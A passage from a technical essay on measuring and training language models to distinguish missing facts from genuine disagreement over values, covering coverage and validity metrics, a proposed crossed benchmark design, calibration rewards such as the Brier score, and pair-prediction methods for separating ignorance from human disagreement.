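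Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with neutrality, using the ratings of political slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected. Models that represented more views tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. A bland, centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most views, so the two measures may well differ. But the comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions, and with seven models chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about a third of the time. Although the comparison is good evidence that neutrality can't be used as a measure of coverage, it gives little support to the idea that developers must trade one for the other.

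### Coverage needs a check on validity

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. In a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with validity. If O_H is the set of views that people support and O_M is the set that the model presents, then

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| ÷ |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| ÷ |O_M|

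Suppose a city's residents hold four views on the drinks tax. A short reply presents only two of them, so its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5 and its validity is 2/2 = 1. A longer reply presents three of them, along with three views that nobody holds. Its coverage is higher, at 3/4 = 0.75, but its validity is lower, at 3/6 = 0.5. A reader of the longer reply would learn about one more real view but would be unable to tell the real views from the invented ones.

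Repetition causes a similar problem, because a reply that words the liberty objection in three ways may seem to contain three views. To prevent double counting, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, pair a model's view with a human one only if each is the other's closest match. They then remove both views before looking for the next pair. They also divide the number of distinct views in a reply by the total number it lists.

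A view can be valid in this sense and still rest on a false belief. If many residents wrongly believe that the tax applies to milk, their objection belongs to O_H, and the score does not penalize a reply for repeating it uncorrected. OvertonBench has the same gap because it takes its definition of a reasonable answer from Sorensen and colleagues, who include any answer that large parts of the population would agree with. A test of whether replies separate facts from values therefore has to check each view's factual premises as well as its popularity.

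### When a one-sided answer scores well

Judges may also reward a reply for taking their side. OvertonBench asks participants how well a reply represents their own perspective, so a supporter of gun control has no reason to mark down a reply that argues only for gun control. The weighted score makes this problem worse. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, more than seven of the eight models tested. Its unweighted score would be 0.169, lower than any of theirs, so the unweighted score is much less prone to this problem.

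Replacing human raters with a language model also risks misranking individual models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions, and the resulting scores ranked models much as people's ratings did, with an average correlation of 0.88. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest predicted score of the eight models, 0.33, and the second-lowest score based on people's ratings, 0.23. An error of that size could lead a developer to release the wrong version of a model.

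Language models seem especially poor at noticing that a case is controversial. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) scored them with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. The models scored 81–87% when judging whether content was acceptable overall, but only 23–32% when reviewing it for controversial or sensitive cases. They also tended to flag too much content as possibly fabricated.

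### Benchmarks that do part of the job

Several other benchmarks measure parts of what a full test would need. For facts, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, 2026) labelled 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. Each label uses evidence from websites chosen in advance and has a reference date, so a correct label does not become an error if the facts later change. All six models they tested were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking supplementary ones, a difference that an average over all claims would have hidden.

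*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measures coverage of views by splitting people's free-form responses into separate claims and counting how many of those claims a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, so a test that uses only neutral prompts may overstate how many views real users see.

*VAL-Bench* (2025) measures whether a model keeps the same stance when prompts approach an issue from opposite sides. A model could do well by giving the same one-sided answer each time, so stability and coverage need separate scores. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two in *Coordinates of Capability*.

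*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) provides the closest existing measure of unmarked value judgements. A panel of language models checks each reply for four faults: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded or lopsided wording, leaving out one side's facts or arguments, and making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence supplied. The last fault includes any claim about what ought to be done, so the panel would catch "The evidence shows that cities should tax sugary drinks". But it would apparently also fault a reply that recommends the tax and openly names the value behind the recommendation.

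None of these benchmarks varies what the model knows separately from what people value, so none can show whether a model confuses the two.

### A proposed test

This proposed test uses illustrative examples, thresholds and sample sizes. It crosses two properties of a question: whether the model has the relevant facts, and whether informed people agree about the values.

| | Informed people agree about the values | Informed people disagree about the values |
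|---|---|---|
| **The model has the facts** | Pipe A contains lead and pipe B does not. Which should the city replace first? | A city's drinks tax cut sales by a fifth, and few residents shopped elsewhere. Should the city keep it? |
| **The model lacks the facts** | One of two pipes contains lead. Which should the city replace first? | A city has had a drinks tax for a year. Should the city keep it? |

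A good reply to the top-left question says "Pipe A". The reply to the bottom-left question should suggest testing the pipes and leave values out. The reply to the top-right question should explain how people weigh health against free choice, without suggesting that more sales figures would settle the matter. The reply to the bottom-right question should address both the factual uncertainty and the disagreement over values.

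Another group would contain mixed questions on which experts dispute the evidence, such as the long-term effect of drinks taxes on health. For these questions, the reply should say that the evidence is unsettled. In the bottom row, someone has the missing fact, so the reply should say where to find it.

All the questions ask what somebody should do, so a model can't identify a question's cell from its form. The two rows also use the same questions, with the facts supplied in one row and left out of the other. Adding the sales figures to the drinks-tax question should remove the reply's doubt about sales without removing its account of the conflicting values.

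### Labelling the cells

To label the rows, researchers need a dated source for each fact and a separate check of whether the model knows it. They could ask for the fact alone 20 times in several wordings, count it as known if at least 18 answers are right and as unknown if no more than two are, and drop the questions in between. The label must depend on accuracy, not on agreement between samples. Researchers should report consistent false answers separately, since repeated sampling cannot detect them. Each label applies to only one model, since a newer model may know more.

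The columns are harder to label, because a split in opinion may come from different beliefs about the facts. The clinical study partly prevented this by rejecting cases that turned on evidence and giving every physician the same information. But in the case of the premature baby, the extent of any disability is uncertain. Two physicians with identical values could choose differently because one expects a better outcome. A split can be attributed to values only if people share the relevant beliefs, and giving them the same information doesn't ensure that.

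Researchers could check whether a disagreement survives shared facts in four steps:

1. Ask about 200 people for their verdict and their forecast of the effects.
2. Give them a fact sheet that people on both sides have approved, and test whether they understood it.
3. Ask for a verdict again, on the assumption that the stated effects are certain. Have respondents restate the assumption and give their main reason.
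4. Repeat the question two weeks later, to separate people who disagree with one another from people who cannot decide.

Suppose 55% support the drinks tax at the start. If support rises to 92% once everyone assumes the tax works, most of the disagreement was about its effects, and the question does not belong in the right-hand column. If support stays near 55%, the disagreement is more likely about values. A reasonable rule for the right-hand column would require at least 25% of people on the smaller side after step 3, where the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The left-hand column would require at least 95% agreement.

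Some respondents will not accept the assumption. Excluding them could remove more people from one side than the other, so researchers should report how many they excluded from each side. Agreement in a survey does not prove that a verdict is right, as the example of slavery showed. Reviewers should check whether the sample leaves out people affected by the question.

### Scoring the replies

Readers who do not know which cell a question came from would judge whether each reply mentions that a relevant fact is missing or uncertain, and whether it mentions that people who accept the same facts disagree. For each kind of doubt, the score is the average of two rates: how often the reply mentions the doubt when it is present, and how often it leaves the doubt out when it is absent. A model that always mentions both doubts scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, so it averages 50%,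 the same as a model that never mentions either.

Two error rates go with these scores. The rate of false balance is the share of replies in the top-left cell that present the answer as open. The rate of unmarked value judgements is the share of replies in the right-hand column that give a verdict without saying it rests on a disputed value. The table shows what three simple policies would score.

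| Policy | Doubt about facts identified | Doubt about values identified | False balance | Unmarked value judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a firm verdict | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always say that facts and values are both in doubt | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Mention only the doubts that are present | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A benchmark that measured only one of the two errors would give a perfect score to one of the first two policies.

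The content of the replies needs its own measures. For factual claims, researchers can compare stated confidence with the truth using the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A claim made with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Because the score also improves when a model knows more, researchers should check calibration separately. Given what Niwa and colleagues found, they should also calculate a separate average for claims that directly answer the question.

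For values, the survey in step 3 supplies the reference views, grouped by the reasons people gave. Researchers would report unweighted coverage and validity, leave out groups with only one or two members, and flag any view that a reply supports with a false premise. Each group would rate whether the reply represents its view fairly, and everyone would also say whether the reply makes clear that other informed people disagree. The second question gives people who agree with a one-sided reply a reason to rate it lower.

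The same questions could test repeated sampling. If a model's verdicts split evenly on both the unlabelled pipes and the tax with known effects, semantic entropy will be the same for both. If the model behaves like those in the clinical study, entropy may be near zero on the tax, which would make a disputed question look settled. Researchers could then check whether methods that analyze the reasons or vary the facts identify the right cell more often.

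Language models could do some of the scoring if they first passed a check. Researchers could write replies with known faults, such as a well-argued case for one side, a list of invented objections, and a balanced reply that casts doubt on a settled fact. They would mix these with good replies of the same length and have both people and models score them. If a model scores the well-argued one-sided case above a good reply, researchers should not use it to score the rest of the test.

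## Training a model to separate ignorance from disagreement

Chatbots may give steady verdicts on divisive questions partly because of how developers reward answers in training. Suppose 60% of people would choose answer A to a moral question and 40% would choose B, and a model earns one point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. If it says A in a share r of its replies, it can expect this many points per reply:

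0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

Suppose 60% of people answer A and the rest answer B (r = 0.6). If the model is rewarded for matching a randomly chosen person's answer, copying the human split earns 0.52 on average, while always saying A earns 0.6, the most possible. If the model is rewarded for giving the majority's answer, copying the split earns 0.6 on average and always saying A earns 1. Both rewards train the model to stop giving the minority's answer, even if nobody thinks that answer is wrong.

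A proper scoring rule avoids this by asking for a probability and giving the best expected score to an honest one. The Brier score is such a rule. If the model reports a probability q that a random person will choose A, its expected penalty is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

The penalty is 0.40 if the model reports 100%, 0.25 if it reports 50%, and lowest, at 0.24, if it reports 60%. The last two penalties are so close that a model needs many examples to learn to tell a 60–40 split from an even one.

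### Do reasoning models predict disagreement worse?

Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, which they receive when a program confirms that their answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested how well such models predict disagreement among annotators, the people who label texts for research. The five sets of labels covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

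If p is the share of annotators who gave a label and p̂ is the model's prediction of that share, the study's two main measures are:

- **Variance correlation:** the correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across texts. It is high if the model expects disagreement on the texts that divided people.
- **Distributional alignment:** the average of |p − p̂|, where lower is better.

Both are necessary. If 20% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%, the annotators' labels and the model's prediction both have a variance of 0.16, but the prediction is wrong by 60 percentage points.

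Asking a model to state the share of people who chose each label worked much better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. Stated shares were better in 95% of the comparisons on variance correlation and 92.5% of those on distributional alignment. Repeated asking was better only at predicting which label most people chose.

The researchers also tested the models on up to 200 especially divisive texts from each set. The models trained on verifiable rewards came closer to the human split than ordinary models in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. The table shows the average error on these texts, in percentage points, across the five sets and all model sizes.

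| Model | Without worked examples | With five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, answering directly | 26 | 24 |
| Ordinary model, reasoning first | 21 | 24 |
| Model trained on verifiable rewards | 25 | 26 |

Reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem, since it helped the ordinary models. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took account of people's different backgrounds. They suspect that training on problems with one right answer causes this. However, they compared finished models, which may differ in more than the rewards used to train them.

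The divisive texts are also an odd test, because always predicting 50% would give a smaller error than any in the table. Between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority on each text, so that prediction would be wrong by at most 17 points. Results were mixed on randomly chosen texts, where a model also has to recognise agreement. Human data helped more consistently than any style of reasoning. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels, had an average error of 16 points on the divisive texts.

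*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also reports that current post-training can make models worse at matching distributions and at covering the range of possible outputs. It proposes further training on a collection of tasks that call for varied answers. To its authors' knowledge, this is the first method to improve on pretrained models at matching distributions, so the damage from post-training seems avoidable.

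### Rewarding honest confidence about facts

On factual questions, a small change to the reward can make a model's confidence more accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.64. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01. Under the usual reward of 1 or 0, a wild guess costs nothing, however confidently the model states it.

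This reward encourages accuracy as well as honesty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, and that reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p minus the entropy of p, which is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 when p is 0.5. The model could do better by giving a birthday of 31 February with zero confidence, which earns 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25, more than the impossible date, which still earns 0.

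Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
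|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, but that was less than half the error of the model rewarded only for correctness. The new reward also made the model less likely to express high confidence in contradictory answers when the researchers sampled it repeatedly.

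### Why this reward does not suit contested questions

For a question like assisted death, c has no value until somebody decides which verdict is correct. If a developer counts the majority's verdict as correct, a model that knows the majority view should state it with 100% confidence, even if the split is 60–40. Ni and colleagues make the same point about annotators, noting that such a model has no calibration error but its confidence hides the disagreement.

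The developer could instead check each verdict against a randomly chosen person's. If 60% of people agree with a verdict, the best confidence is 60%, which is the share of people who agree, not the chance that the verdict is right. The model would then express 60% confidence both in a date it has a 60% chance of getting right and in a moral view it knows 60% of people hold. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A developer who rewards confidence on contested questions therefore has to specify what the confidence is about.

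### Matching confidence to a split among people

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to estimate how much people disagree about whether a text is sarcastic, offensive or positive in tone. The model gives a label, a short rationale, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1 that should match the share of annotators who would choose that label.

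In the first stage of training, the model imitates examples. GPT-4o wrote the example rationales after seeing how the annotators had voted. Each rationale justifies the majority label and points out what might make people disagree. The weight of each part depends on C, the share of annotators who chose the majority label:

| Part of the answer | Weight | Unanimous text | 60–40 text |
|---|---|---|---|
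| Label | C − 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rationale | 0.1 × (1 − C + 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model therefore learns labels mainly from clear cases and explanations of disagreement mainly from divisive ones.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. One part of the score is 1 − |pₘ − pₕ|, where pₘ is the share of "offensive" votes implied by the model's answer and pₕ is the actual share. If 60% of annotators called a post offensive, the label "offensive" scores 1 with a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.65 with a confidence of 0.95. The other part is GPT-4o-mini's grade of the rationale. When annotators split 60–40 on a text, 71% of that grade depends on how well the rationale identifies the source of disagreement, compared with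 14% when they are unanimous.

For Qwen3 8B, ordinary training on majority labels left an average gap of 22 percentage points between the model's implied split and the annotators'. Adding rationales and confidences to the training examples reduced the gap to 16 points, and the full method reduced it to 15. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model the splits rather than the special weights and rewards. Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 83% to 84%.

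Absolute error works poorly when few people have voted. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 90% of people would call a certain kind of post offensive. Five annotators will all call such a post offensive 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so absolute error rewards the model most for predicting 100%, which leaves out the 10% who disagree. Squared error would reward it most for predicting 90%. Lu and colleagues had five annotators for each post in their offensiveness dataset, so this could have affected their results.

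The model's ability to predict disagreement also transferred poorly between tasks. Before training, the correlation between its implied splits and the annotators' was 0.58 on offensiveness. Training on offensiveness raised this to 0.75, but training on sarcasm lowered it to 0.53. Training a model on disagreement about sarcasm may therefore do little to help it predict disagreement about moral questions.

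### Rewarding a reply for the views it covers

A 60–40 split does not explain why people disagree. The Overton method of Fu and colleagues uses the one-to-one matching described earlier to reward a model for presenting the views themselves. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 everyday situations with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. They then removed repetitions and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives.

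The model first imitates about 16,000 examples that list the perspectives and then summarise them. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply can earn three rewards:

- up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives that it covers
- up to 0.3 points for the share of its own perspectives that are distinct
- up to 0.2 points for following the format.

The second reward keeps the model from padding its replies with repetition. When Fu and colleagues removed it, replies kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, and the share of distinct perspectives fell from 98% to 91% on situations with five reference views. Coverage hardly changed, so the extra text was mostly repetition. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score from 55 to 44 out of 100.

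On new situations from the same collection, the method raised Qwen3 8B's coverage score to 47, from 27 when a prompt asked for several views. GPT-5.4 scored 39 with such a prompt. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.34 with a prompt alone to 0.43, but the trained model no longer beat GPT-5.4, which scored 0.44. Part of the gain on the first test may therefore reflect familiarity with how ValuePrism divides and words its perspectives.

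Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their reference views may favour majority groups. The coverage reward also gives the same credit for every reference perspective, whether it rests on a forecast or a value. A reply about a drinks tax could receive the full reward without explaining which objections might be resolved by better sales figures.

### Predicting two answers at once

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to distinguish a split it has learned from its own ignorance, which neither of these methods does. They train it to predict two independent answers to the same question. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which can help a student who was guessing but not one who already knows the material.

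Suppose a model gives 3 July (A) and 15 June (B) equal probability as a chemist's birthday, and knows that reliable sources agree on the date. If one source says 3 July, the next will too. On assisted death, suppose the model knows that people are evenly split between yes (A) and no (B). One person's answer then gives no information about the next person's. The model should predict these pairs:

| Pair of answers | Chemist's birthday | Assisted death |
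|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AB | 0 | 1/4 |
| BA | 0 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In both columns, the first answer is A half the time, so the single-answer distribution p is the same. The non-identifiability proof of Tomov and colleagues covers only methods that use p alone. Pairs of answers contain more information, because many different pair distributions can have the same p.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much seeing one answer changes the prediction of the next:

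V = p(A) × [p(A | A) − p(A)]

Here p(A | A) is the probability that the second answer is A, given that the first was. For the birthday, V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For assisted death, V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between the model's probability for A and the true share of A answers. In the birthday example, the true share of sources that say 3 July is either 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.5 has a squared gap of 0.25 in either case, which matches V.

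In an intermediate case, a model might know that opinion on some local law is unevenly divided but not which side is ahead. If it thinks support is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, it should predict AA and BB 34% of the time each and AB and BA 16% each. V is then 0.09.

The model has to learn this from pairs of real answers during training. Asking an ordinary chatbot the same question twice does not reveal it, because the answers from two fresh conversations are independent draws from the same p. All four pairs would therefore have a probability of one quarter for the birthday as well.

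Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with an example about X-rays. A model gives each of many scans a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which. If one doctor labels each scan, about half the labels are yes in both cases. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on about half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

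Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of answers. Their standard, higher-order calibration, applies to each group of questions for which a model makes the same prediction. The model must correctly predict both the average of the true shares in that group and how they vary. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average for the group.

Two answers per question are enough for some measures of uncertainty but not for all. Suppose a model predicts that an answer will be A half the time and that both answers in a pair will be A 35% of the time. The questions might all divide people unevenly, with 82% choosing A on half of them and 18% choosing A on the other half. Or 40% of the questions might be settled facts, with A and B right equally often, while the other 60% split people evenly. Both groups of questions produce pairs and sets of three answers at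 the same rates, so they can be told apart only with at least four answers per question. Even then, all four answers are A for 22% of questions in the first group and 24% in the second, so telling the groups apart takes a lot of data.

### How well pair prediction has worked

Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on small, blurry photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. Their best pair-prediction model estimated its average squared error as 0.054, and its true error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 when its true error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the ensemble still estimated 0.014, although its true error had risen to 0.148. The pair model's estimate rose to 0.153, close to its true error of 0.150.

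The researchers also trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true statements. One reply might name the digit and another might say only that it is even, so the answers vary whether or not the model has learned the digit. Filtering answers by how much the pair predictions changed removed false statements better than grouping answers by meaning did. But the model sometimes produced impossible confidence values, especially after a malformed first answer. Calibrating a model over whole sentences is much harder than calibrating one over ten picture labels.

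In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tested a related idea on a recent model, gpt-5.6-terra, without retraining it. The model predicts how people will divide, and a small statistical program learns how many human votes that prediction should count as. If a prediction of an even split counts as five votes and ten people then vote 9 to 1, the combined estimate of the majority's share is (2.5 + 9) ÷ 15, or 77%. As votes accumulate, the estimated ignorance shrinks, but the estimated disagreement remains.

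Lail first used 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's actual error but only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The model's stated confidence was unreliable, averaging 91 out of 100 when the model had no information about a die's bias.

The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Collecting more labels where estimated ignorance was highest removed 83% more error than collecting them where entropy was highest. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the method identifies which questions a model has learned poorly.

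### What agreement and division leave out

Pair prediction can show that a model has learned that people disagree, but not what they disagree about. If a city's residents are evenly split, the four pairs are equally likely whether the residents disagree about a fact, such as whether the drinks tax applies to milk, or a value, such as how much liberty matters.

The results also depend on where the answers come from. If strangers guess the chemist's birthday, their guesses will differ, and a model that predicts this correctly will have a V near zero even though it doesn't know the date. If the answers come from websites that copied the same false date, the answers will agree, and the model may become confident in that date. The answers therefore have to come from independent sources with good access to the fact.

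For moral questions, V measures ignorance about what people think. As the slavery example showed, predicting opinion perfectly does not reveal which side is right. The calculation does not determine whether a division is legitimate or whether a minority has the better argument.

### A possible training recipe

The following recipe is a proposal that combines these methods. There seems to be no published test of the whole combination.

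1. **Collect several independent answers to each question.** For facts, use reliable sources that did not copy one another. For forecasts, ask experts who have seen the same evidence. For verdicts, ask people to assume the same stated facts, as in the crossed test design.
2. **Train the model to predict sets of answers.** Pairs are the minimum, and some questions should have four or more answers. The model should predict forecasts and verdicts separately.
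3. **Train the replies.** Use the reward of Damani and colleagues for factual claims that somebody can check. For contested verdicts, reward coverage of distinct views, and subtract points for false premises that the reply leaves uncorrected. Add a reward for naming the right kind of doubt.
4. **Test the model on topics that were not in its training.** The crossed design would suit this test too.

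Because the stated facts in step 1 help to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, the predicted answers could guide the reply:

| What the model predicts | What the reply should convey |
|---|---|
| Sources agree on a fact, but the model can't tell what they say. | The model does not know, and the user can check a named source. |
| Experts make different forecasts. | The evidence is disputed. |
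| People who assume the same facts reach different verdicts. | The disagreement is probably about values. |
| People who assume the same facts agree, but the model can't tell on what. | The model does not know how people judge the matter. |

When more than one row applies to a mixed question such as the drinks tax, the reply should mention each kind of doubt.

### Risks of training models this way

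The model may learn to add the same hedge to every reply. Suppose a reply gains a point for saying "people disagree about this" when they do and loses a point when they don't. If 80% of the training questions are contested, a model that always says this earns an average of 0.6 points per reply without telling contested questions from settled ones. With equal numbers of each, it would average zero. The two groups should also share topics and wording, as in the examples proposed for training a probe. In their instructions, Lu and colleagues suggested expressing uncertainty with words such as "although" or "however", but a model can easily use these without identifying a real source of disagreement. Graders should therefore require the reply to name the disputed fact or value.

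Unrepresentative annotators are a less visible problem. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, with 70% support for assisted death in one and 30% in the other. National support is 50%, but if 80% of the annotators come from the first group, support in the training data will be 62%. A model could learn that figure perfectly and have a V of zero, so V would not reveal that the figure is wrong for the country. Developers can adjust the weights if they know which groups are missing, but they may not have asked about the characteristic that matters, such as disability. Small samples can also miss minorities. Thirty annotators will include nobody from a 10% minority about 4% of the time, and five annotators will include nobody from it about 59% of the time.

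The hardest part is deciding who counts as reasonable. The coverage reward requires a list of acceptable views, and popularity is a poor way to choose them, because a rule that included any view held by at least 5% of people could admit a common prejudice and exclude the considered position of a small religious community. Surveying only people who pass a test on the facts would remove some errors, but whoever writes the test can also use it to exclude opponents. A developer could publish the list with the reason for each exclusion and let outside reviewers, including people who hold the excluded views, challenge them. Someone would still have to rule on the challenges, and that person's values would shape what the model tells its users.
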